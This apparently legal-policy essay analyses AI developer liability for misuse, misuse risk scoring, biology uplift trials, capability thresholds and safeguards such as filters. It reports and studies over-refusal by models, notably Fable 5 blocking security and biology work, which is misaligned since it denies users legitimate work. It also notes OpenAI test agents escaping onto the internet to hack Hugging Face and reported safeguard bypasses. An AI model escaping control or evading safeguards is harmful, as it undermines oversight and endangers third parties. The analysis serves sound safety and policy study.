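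Abungu would have those courts ask instead whether broad categories of harm are foreseeable. Abungu argues that an autonomous agent may foreseeably injure someone through misalignment (pursuing aims its makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse, and that this should be enough to establish a duty. States such as Iowa and Nebraska already presume a duty but let judges set it aside on policy grounds. Abungu would reserve that power for extraordinary cases, such as those involving national security. Juries would still look closely at the facts when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a developer could win.

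The justification for this liability is that developers choose to make their systems opaque and autonomous. They could use simpler models whose workings people can follow, but they prefer accuracy and commercial success, so they should not benefit from the resulting unpredictability. This argument is stronger for malfunction than for misuse. Misuse is hard to predict mostly because nobody knows the user's plan, and a perfectly transparent model wouldn't reveal it. Some of the simpler models that Abungu mentions, such as decision trees, also can't do most of what a language model does, so developers are really choosing whether to build language models at all.

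The categorical rule is simpler to justify in misuse cases. Leading developers have publicly pledged to test their models for misuse, so they can hardly argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that ordinary people can't reliably predict how AI systems will behave. The systems' creators could predict this better with enough time and effort, but they currently have the least incentive to try. Rane would base responsibility on what each party knew about the system and how responsibly it acted on that knowledge. Developers could help their case by publishing full analyses of a model's behaviour and having independent testers examine it in realistic use.

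### Gun makers and internet providers

Gun makers, like AI developers, have customers who commit crimes with their products. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*, Mexico sued American gun makers over weapons that traffickers had bought from dealers and supplied to drug cartels. A 2005 federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse. To avoid that protection, Mexico argued that the makers had aided and abetted illegal sales by the dealers. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim in June 2025 because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in the dealers' crimes, and failing to stop a customer's crime does not in itself count as helping to commit it.

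*Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* concerned an internet provider, Cox, that kept serving customers after repeated notices that they were pirating music. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use the service that way, not merely because it knew about the infringement. A provider shows that intent if, for example, it encourages infringement or tailors the service to it.

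Neither decision defeats a negligence claim, though developers will cite both. The decisions concern when one party shares liability for another's wrong, which requires something close to intent, while negligence concerns the developer's own carelessness and requires no intent. AI developers also have no equivalent of the 2005 gun statute. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for what their users post, but Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers text an AI system generates.

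If a customer films a robot carrying a rifle and the maker then sells that customer ten more robots, the maker is not an accomplice unless it intends to help with a crime. But it may be liable for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier had reason to think would misuse it. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which shields gun sellers from most lawsuits over criminal misuse, still allows these claims.

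### What courts have decided about AI so far

The early suits against chatbot developers mostly concern users who harmed themselves. In the leading ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the main claims over a teenager's suicide and held that the chatbot was a product under product liability law. Courts assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so this court made no finding that the company was at fault. Ramakrishnan records that the parties agreed in January 2026 to settle the case, along with four related ones.

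Treating models as products would help some plaintiffs, and the EU has done so in its Product Liability Directive, which expressly covers software. But US product liability applies only to harm from something a company has sold or distributed, so it wouldn't cover harm from a model stolen from the developer, though negligence law could.

*First County Bank v. OpenAI Foundation* involves violence against someone other than the user. According to the complaint, filed in a California state court on 11 December 2025, ChatGPT reinforced a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and he killed her. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI cut its safety testing short. The allegations describe a model that made a disturbed person more dangerous, rather than one that did what a criminal asked, so a win for the plaintiff would not establish liability for ordinary misuse.

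*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* is closer to ordinary misuse. The plaintiff's amended complaint, dated 15 January 2026, alleges that users got the company's chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised fake images of her. The case was then at the pleading stage in a federal court in New York. A complaint sets out one side's case, so it is not evidence that a court will recognise a duty to people whom a model's users abuse.

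### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. Weil, who compares advanced AI with blasting and keeping pet tigers, argues that courts deciding negligence consider only whether the developer failed to take a precaution. A developer that took every known precaution would therefore not be liable, even if it should not have released the model. A strictly liable developer would have to consider the whole risk before release. If a model also brought benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, Weil would have the government subsidise them.

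Ramakrishnan replies that courts can already find a company negligent for deciding to release a product. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for instance, Pennsylvania's highest court held that a company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

Ramakrishnan's stronger objection is that strict liability for misuse would cover too much. If a model taught programming so well that a beginner learned to break into databases, the developer would have to pay for the theft, even though its model had only taught programming well. The developer would then have a reason to make its models refuse any question that a few people might abuse, such as one about safe doses of a common medicine. A general subsidy wouldn't change this, because the developer would receive it whether or not its models answered, and would still save money by having them refuse.

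Advocates could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could separate these capabilities from others. Running a cyberattack on a power grid, finding flaws in complex code and finding flaws in simple code differ mainly in how much harm they are likely to cause, which courts already weigh in negligence cases. Courts have also declined to treat gun sales as abnormally dangerous, reasoning that the danger lies in improper use. These objections are persuasive for programming lessons and medical questions but weaker for pathogen design, where few legitimate users would lose anything.

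Some harms are also too large for any developer to pay for. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible catastrophe costing $200 billion. The developer can choose between three safety regimes, and without any of them the chance of catastrophe is 2%. The last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment if always liable |
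|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

For a strictly liable developer, the cost of each regime plus the expected payment comes to $60 million, $75 million and $205 million. The developer chooses the basic regime, which has the lowest total, although spending another $40 million would reduce the expected harm by $1 billion. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care pays no damages. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer would pay only $50 million for that regime, less than the total for the basic one.

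Ramakrishnan says negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime, but the example doesn't support this. The Hand formula does require that regime, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents a further $800 million in expected harm. But it would cost the developer $190 million more than the basic regime, and the developer would avoid an expected payment of only $50 million. A developer that cared only about money would choose the basic regime and risk bankruptcy.

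The example therefore supports Ramakrishnan's broader conclusion that liability is not enough, and that regulators or independent experts must check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt. In 2024 Ramakrishnan thought such regulation might be premature, but has since changed position because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

### A crime of failing to prevent harm

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new corporate crime because damages compensate victims without declaring that anyone did wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face didn't sue, and partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage. Slabe argues that no existing crime squarely fitted the incident. The law usually requires a human with a guilty mind whose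 acts count as the company's, and an AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager.

The proposal follows a 2023 British statute that makes large organisations liable for failing to prevent fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold, and that the company had developed and deployed the system. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions to prevent the system from causing, or materially assisting or encouraging, such harm. A court could order a convicted company to withdraw a model or run a supervised compliance programme.

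Slabe is sympathetic to strict liability for compensation but rejects it for this crime, because convicting a company that had done everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and could discourage useful work.

No user misused OpenAI's agents, but the offence could also apply when a criminal directs an agent to attack a hospital. It fits less well when a model only answers a question, because the harmful conduct is then mostly the user's. It is reasonable to make the company prove that it took precautions, since it holds the evidence. But its defence would depend on which safeguards are reasonable, and that question, which also decides breach in negligence, has not been settled for AI. This uncertainty is harder to accept here than in a dispute over damages, because the company may end up with a criminal record.

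### Misuse duties in statutes

Legislatures have so far preferred to make developers assess and report risks. Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as part of their risk management. The EU approved a delay in June 2026, so those duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, add that AI agents don't necessarily count as high-risk.

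The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains relatively little about malicious misuse, whereas the code of practice that accompanies it requires extensive measures against it. But the code is voluntary, so a developer may try to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

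California's SB 1047 would have set a negligence standard for AI by requiring developers to take reasonable care against critical harms, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and they must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

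SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. This could happen, for example, because a model gave expert help with a biological weapon or carried out a cyberattack largely on its own. The law excludes information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, which amounts to a test of marginal risk. The injured patient, the woman in the fake images and anyone hurt by an armed robot would probably all fall outside the definition.

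New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), published by the law firm, describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits are useful because outsiders can't tell from a published framework alone whether the company follows it.

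Victims can't sue for damages under the California or New York law, but either could still affect a negligence case. Choi explains that violating a safety statute can itself prove unreasonable conduct in some circumstances, and that following official standards is persuasive evidence of care but doesn't guarantee that the developer will win.

### Safety records as evidence

A developer that investigates misuse creates documents that a victim's lawyers can use. An internal test may show that the company knew its model could help with break-ins, which supports a claim for punitive damages as well as compensation. If the company drops a safeguard it promised in a published framework, the victim can cite the framework to argue that a reasonable developer would have kept the safeguard. Ramakrishnan considers this effect of liability especially troubling for AI, because society depends on developers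 to discover what their models can do.

The same records can also help a developer. OpenAI is defending a suit over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine, and its November 2025 answer cited its testing and published safety scorecard. Careful companies therefore have some reason to keep good records, but careless ones have more to gain by not investigating risks, unless the law penalises ignorance.

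Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider making a developer that loses a negligence case pay extra damages if it failed to look for the harm, failed to disclose it, or did not hire independent experts to investigate such risks. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for that failure. But these penalties would apply only after someone had been hurt and won in court. Ramakrishnan doubts that they would outweigh a developer's incentive to avoid learning about the risks, and favors requiring developers to investigate them before harm occurs.

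## How to analyse misuse before release

A developer can take most of its method for analysing misuse from ordinary risk management. Righetti and Boulanin adapted that method for robotics researchers deciding whether to publish their work, and it also suits a company deciding whether to sell a product. The developer lists the harmful uses, estimates how likely and how severe each one is, and weighs the risk against the benefits. It then accepts, avoids, mitigates or transfers the risk. Before weighing the risk, a product developer should also subtract the harm that people could already do with other tools.

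### Listing harmful uses and scoring them

Righetti and Boulanin think the list of misuse scenarios for robots is fairly easy to write, because the general ones are familiar: military operations, terrorist attacks, crime and surveillance. The list for a language model is much longer. In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogued risks in general-purpose AI. Developers can use the catalogue as a checklist, though Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it isn't exhaustive. They also suggest hiring specialists who know the literature and past incidents.

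A harmful use that nobody lists never gets a score, so the rest of the analysis misses it. Checklists are least likely to catch uses specific to one product. A developer can find some of these by imagining the reverse of each of the product's functions. In 2021 two researchers did this with MegaSyn, a program that designs drug molecules and normally penalises toxic ones, by making it reward toxicity instead. Within hours a six-year-old laptop had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxins, as Anderljung and Hazell recount in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023). The program predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

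Righetti and Boulanin estimate the likelihood of misuse from the maturity of the work, the form of its release and the expertise needed to misuse it. A finished software package is easier to misuse than a theoretical paper. Code in a public repository reaches more people than a paper behind a paywall, but even an expert may be unable to use poorly documented code. The field also matters, because research on robot swarms is more useful to an attacker than research on surgical robots. They judge severity by who or what the misuse would hurt, whether it would happen once in one place or repeatedly over a wide area, and whether the harm would be direct.

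The developer then rates likelihood and severity as low (1), medium (2) or high (3) and multiplies the two ratings.

| Likelihood | Low severity (1) | Medium severity (2) | High severity (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medium (2) | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| High (3) | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A low-scoring risk may need no action or only basic controls. Developers should reduce a medium-scoring risk, and either drastically reduce or avoid a high-scoring one.

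### Scoring the four-legged robot

All three likelihood factors make the four-legged robot easier to misuse than most robotics research. It is a finished product, anyone can buy it, and the payload mount saves the owner most of the engineering. The scores below are illustrative.

| Harmful use | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening neighbours or passers-by | 3 | 1 | 3 |
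| Following and filming someone | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Carrying a gun that the owner fires from a distance | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Carrying a bomb into a building | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The developer might accept the risk that owners frighten their neighbours, since an ordinary dog can do that. It could avoid much of the gun risk by selling the robot without a payload mount, or mitigate it by keeping the mount and limiting how customers may use it. It could also transfer the risk, by which Righetti and Boulanin mean steps such as warning other roboticists or alerting a government. This is weaker than transfer in insurance, where someone else pays for the loss. A warning may lead to a useful law, but the robot on sale remains just as dangerous until then.

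The scores are less precise than they look. Righetti and Boulanin's example matrix labels a score of 3 "Medium" in the grid, but the key beneath it puts 3 in the low band. The bomb scores 3, so the developer could use the matrix to justify either doing nothing about it or taking measures against it. The key also puts 6, the gun's score, in both the medium and high bands, so the developer could justify either accepting the risk from the gun with some controls or refusing to take it.

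Clearer labels wouldn't fix the arithmetic, because the numbers 1, 2 and 3 only put the levels in order. A high-severity harm isn't necessarily three times as bad as a low-severity one. Suppose low, medium and high likelihood mean chances of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, and low, medium and high severity mean harms of $1,000, $100,000 and $100 million. The expected harm is then $500 from frightening people, $1,000 from filming and $10,000 from the bomb, but the matrix ranks the bomb below filming and level with frightening people.

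A developer can still use the matrix to start a discussion and to see where colleagues disagree. For any use that could kill people, the developer should write down one range for the probability and another for the number of victims, and say where those figures came from.

### Subtracting what people can already do

Suppose 1,000 people attempt a certain kind of fraud each year. Existing tools let 100 of them succeed, and a new AI model would let 110 succeed. The model's marginal risk is the 10 extra frauds, even if all 110 successful fraudsters use it.

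Subtracting what people can already do without the robot changes the order of its risks. The robot adds little for someone who wants to follow and film another person, because a phone or a small drone is cheaper and less conspicuous. The risk that someone mounts a gun on the robot is harder to dismiss. Armed groups already have drones, but an angry customer may not own anything else that can carry a rifle while he stays out of sight.

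The result of a misuse analysis depends heavily on the baseline. A developer that compares each model only with its predecessor will find a small difference every time, even if the total increase is large. If five releases in a row each raise attackers' success rate by 20%, the rate ends up almost two and a half times as high as it started. A developer should therefore compare each model with the tools on sale today, to see what withholding it would achieve, and with a world without such models, to see how much danger the whole industry has added.

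### Weighing the benefits

The matrix has no place for benefits, so the developer has to weigh them separately. Righetti and Boulanin admit that this is partly subjective, and that a company may weigh benefits and risks differently from the people misuse would hurt. They recommend involving people with a range of views. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that, under the EU AI Act, the developer's engineers or managers should not decide alone what counts as an acceptable risk, and that the decision should reflect what society as a whole finds acceptable.

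Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to make the weighing explicit for any one restriction. They multiply two ratios:

Value ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness ratio = (% of misuses caught ÷ % of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

The first ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The second, targetedness, measures how well the restriction separates misuse from legitimate use. The paper's text defines targetedness as the inverse of the ratio in its formula, but only the formula fits its argument. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the legitimate value lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if the result is above 1.

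Restrictions on what a product can do tend to score badly on targetedness, because the developer acts long before the harm and knows little about the context. Police and email providers act later and know more. Anderljung and Hazell therefore give three conditions that make a capability restriction easier to justify:

- Later measures, such as defending victims or punishing offenders, would not work well enough.
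- The harm is large, either in absolute terms or compared with the benefits.
- The restriction barely affects legitimate use.

A program that can design toxins meets these conditions fairly well. Defending a city against a chemical attack is very hard, and the harm could be enormous. The developer could block the most toxic outputs and approve access for the few researchers who need them. Spear phishing, or sending a fraudulent message tailored to one victim, meets the conditions much less well because such a message can read exactly like honest marketing. Anderljung and Hazell would still support some limits on it, chosen partly because they help others detect or trace the messages.

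### A million requests

How many legitimate requests a filter blocks for each misuse it prevents depends heavily on how many requests are malicious. Suppose an AI model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter stops 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It stops 90 malicious requests and 9,999 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate requests for each malicious one. If half the malicious users it stops succeed with another tool, the filter prevents only 45 misuses and blocks about 222 legitimate requests for each.

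The filter is worthwhile only if the average misuse does more than 222 times as much harm as wrongly blocking one legitimate request. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $5 of a user's time, the average misuse must do more than about $1,110 of harm. If the malicious users want help writing insults, the filter does more harm than good. Suppose instead that they want help with a pathogen, and that only one successful request in a million would lead to an outbreak costing $100 billion. The average harm is then $100,000, and the filter prevents about 90 times as much harm as it causes.

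The second calculation needs some evidence for its probability, because a developer can justify almost any restriction by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm. The $5 figure is also doubtful, because the filter may block someone who is developing a vaccine.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching a few more attackers. If the filter caught 99% of malicious requests instead of 90%, the number of legitimate requests it blocks for each malicious one would fall only from 111 to 101. If it instead wrongly blocked 0.1% of legitimate requests rather than 1%, the number would fall to about 11. These figures don't account for blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere.

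Anthropic faced this tradeoff in June 2026 when it released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The company wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and expected them to catch some harmless requests. A weaker model answered those requests instead, which inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does. Still, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the range of affected biology questions as "sometimes comically" broad in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

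Those remaining blocks can also hinder useful research. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* gives this example and adds that sophisticated attackers exploit the resemblance between such work and dangerous tasks by presenting the tasks as ordinary research.

The number of malicious requests is often the least certain figure in such a calculation. A developer that hosts its model can at least count the attempts it detects. WDBO, a Florida broadcaster, reported that Anthropic, in a review of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026, had found people trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. So the number isn't zero, but the count may miss attackers who disguised their purpose well.

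### A trial with 153 novices

Trusilo and Danks wanted developers to test whether a system helps untrained people do harm. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous content, so the trial measured what the models could do when unrestricted.

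For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

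Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a statistically significant difference. More people with AI succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of significance. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and a novice is unlikely to notice such mistakes.

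Hong and colleagues then pooled the results across tasks, in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they didn't finish.

The trial doesn't show that the models added no risk, because far fewer people succeeded than Hong and colleagues had expected. This left only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The pooled estimate is consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. A developer could reasonably release a model on this evidence if the potential harm were mild, but a possible doubling in the number of attackers capable of causing a pandemic would be alarming.

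The trial also gives a reason to distrust scores that rest on expert judgment. Beforehand, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Both predictions were too high, and the large benefit they expected from AI didn't appear. A developer's panel filling in a risk matrix could easily be as far off, in either direction.

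Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and did not ask participants to combine the steps into a whole project. They caution against treating the result as a worst case. The result also comes from novices, and an expert who can spot a wrong DNA sequence may gain much more from the same model.

Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely heavily on written tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question-and-answer tests made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These tests make models easy to compare. But Hong and colleagues chose the models in the trial for their high scores on similar tests, and those scores did not lead to finished laboratory work.

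### From evidence to a decision

Developers use capability thresholds to turn such evidence into decisions. Each threshold describes a dangerous ability, and the developer commits to stronger protections once a model has it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind.

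Anthropic treats its recent models as having reached CB-1, though it finds this hard to establish with full confidence. It first adopted such protections with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and later explained that it did so because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help such people. A developer that followed this rule would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it without protections, and an inconclusive trial would not be enough.

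The evidence on CB-2 comes mostly from experts who work with a model and then rate its help. Biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time. No expert rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. In another exercise, teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease, and the best team of generalists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2 because it produced few new ideas, showed poor strategic judgment and tended to make errors that only an expert would catch. The company still restricted access to the model's advanced biology skills.

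In November 2026 Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their results without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but asks what result would have shown that it had. He expects a future model to bring a step change, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

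Without an answer to Mowshowitz's question, Anthropic can decide that almost any improvement isn't quite enough. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* explains why this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith. No developer can ethically test whether its model helps someone build and release a real biological weapon, so all the evidence is indirect. A developer needs evidence about the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed CB-2, but only has to point to one missing part to conclude that it hasn't.

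The essay's remedy is to add warning levels based on results a developer can measure, and to fix the response to each level in advance. For example, Anthropic could have promised further protections once a model saved a team ten working days. Opus 5.5 would have stayed below that level and Mythos 5.2 would have passed it. Ten days would be a somewhat arbitrary level, and the graders' estimates are rough. But a developer that sets the level before seeing the results can't adjust it to suit a model it wants to sell.

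### Old results and interested judges

Evidence about AI models goes out of date quickly. Two of the companies in Hong and colleagues' trial released new models before the eight weeks were over, and the results appeared six months after the last session. By November 2026 Anthropic was releasing Mythos 5.2, several generations beyond the Claude models in the trial. A finding that a model adds little risk therefore shouldn't reassure anyone about its successors. A finding that a model is dangerous stays relevant for longer because newer models are usually more capable, although later safeguards may reduce the risk. Gipiškis and colleagues describe safety engineering as a cycle that continues after a product reaches the market. A developer that has published a model's weights can repeat the analysis, but it can't withdraw the model if the result is bad.

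Developers also judge their own products. Anthropic wrote the CB-2 threshold, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. According to *CB Threat Models*, which summarises the wording Anthropic used for an earlier model, CB-2 once required significant help towards weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold among its changes. Dropping the comparison with COVID-19 makes the new threshold easier to reach, but the model must now replace a rare expert rather than just help a team, which is a harder test to meet. Earlier, in June, Anthropic had conceded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but still placed the model below CB-2.

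Outsiders have broadly accepted Anthropic's verdicts but criticised how it reached them. *Review of the CB risk determination* agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision may rest on the judgement of fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed chemical weapons. One of those three scored the model's usefulness at 0, while the other two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist. With so few experts, replacing one could change the overall assessment. The review also found no sign that Anthropic had asked an independent organisation to check its conclusion about these weapons before release.

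Anthropic does use outside testers for other risks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested how well Mythos 5.2 could automate AI research. The arrangement was unpaid, but METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit its summary. Outside reviewers can also criticise a developer's work. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

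Reviewers need to check a developer's safeguards as well as its tests, because mitigating a risk depends on the safeguards working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that should have blocked help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations. To find this gap, a reviewer would have had to confirm that the filters were running on all of the live service's traffic, because testing the model's knowledge of biology could not have revealed it.

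## Restricting what an AI model will do, and for whom

If a misuse analysis shows that a model could help someone do serious harm, the developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, or give fuller access only to verified users. Developers usually combine several of these capability restrictions because each fails in a different way.

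### What each restriction acts on

Removing material from the training data limits what the model learns. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse* gives the example of OpenAI, which removed sexual and violent content from the data for its image generator DALL-E 3. The developer has to do this before training, so addressing a danger discovered later this way requires training the model again. Removal also affects every user, since a model that has learned nothing about malicious software can't help defenders either. It can also fail, because a model may infer the missing information from related material.

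Developers can also try to remove knowledge after training, which researchers call unlearning. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) notes that a capability is hard to define, to trace to particular data, and to remove without side effects. Many unlearning methods hide the knowledge instead of deleting it.

Developers can teach a model to refuse irresponsible requests by training it further on examples of how to answer them, or on answers that people or other AI systems have scored. This changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. It also makes the model refuse some harmless requests, and it fails when a user asks in a way the training didn't cover. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4, released in 2023, and cut its rule-breaking responses by 82%. According to Clifford, users still got round the restrictions within 24 hours of the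 model's release.

A filter, or classifier, is a separate and usually much smaller AI system that reads requests or responses and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Claude Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers one known technique and doesn't show how the filter would perform against a new one. Anthropic admitted that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Because filters must work quickly, they also tend to be simpler than the models they guard and may miss things those models can recognize.

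A developer can monitor how an account is used over time. If a filter keeps blocking one user's requests, the developer can warn the user, reduce their access or close the account. Monitoring can reveal a pattern that no single message shows, but the user may have done some harm before the developer acts. Monitoring also threatens privacy, although Clifford notes that a company can study broad patterns of misuse without its staff reading individual conversations.

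Under verified access, the developer checks who a user is and then lifts some of the other restrictions. The check takes time and requires the user to give up some privacy. Verified access fails if a verified user turns out to be malicious or lets someone else use the account.

### The same words from different people

A hospital technician cleaning an infected computer and a criminal planning the next infection might both ask, "How does this persistence mechanism work?" A better filter would identify questions about malicious software more reliably, but it still couldn't distinguish the technician from the criminal.

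Wherever the developer draws the line, it will turn away some honest users and help some dishonest ones, a problem Wybitul calls the dual-use dilemma. Refusal training and filters take some account of the user's situation, but they infer it from what the user writes, which may be a lie. An attacker can also break a harmful project into questions that each look ordinary. To stop that by reading individual messages, the developer would have to block a great many ordinary questions.

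### When a model refuses the wrong person

Strict limits can make defenders' work harder. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, three models from 2024 refused or deflected about one in eight of the defenders' requests. Anthropic put stricter filters on Fable 5 in June 2026, and security professionals soon complained. Sizov (2026), in *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic*, a Ukrainian article that draws on reporting by TechCrunch, quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, who found that the model rejected anything even indirectly related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, said that asking for secure code was enough to get a user moved to a weaker model. These complaints don't show how often the model wrongly refuses requests, because people whose requests succeed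 rarely post about it.

A user can also trigger a filter without typing anything about security. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (Van de Meer, 2026) describes a filter that interrupted a session with Claude Opus 5.5 and passed the task to an older model. Anthropic's filters check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so the cause may be something the user has never seen.

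False alarms do more damage when a model works as an agent on long tasks. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one harmless step in 10,000. Someone who asks ten questions will almost never get a false alarm. An agent that takes 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of triggering the filter at least once, if the errors are independent. If the filter wrongly flags one step in 1,000, the chance rises to 63%.

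OpenAI gave a warning of this kind before it released Astra, the first model it rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reports that the safeguards may mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may get a chance to review the flagged action, but when a company's own software calls the model, the task stops. An integrator building on such a model therefore has to plan for interruptions it cannot predict or overrule.

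### More choices than yes or no

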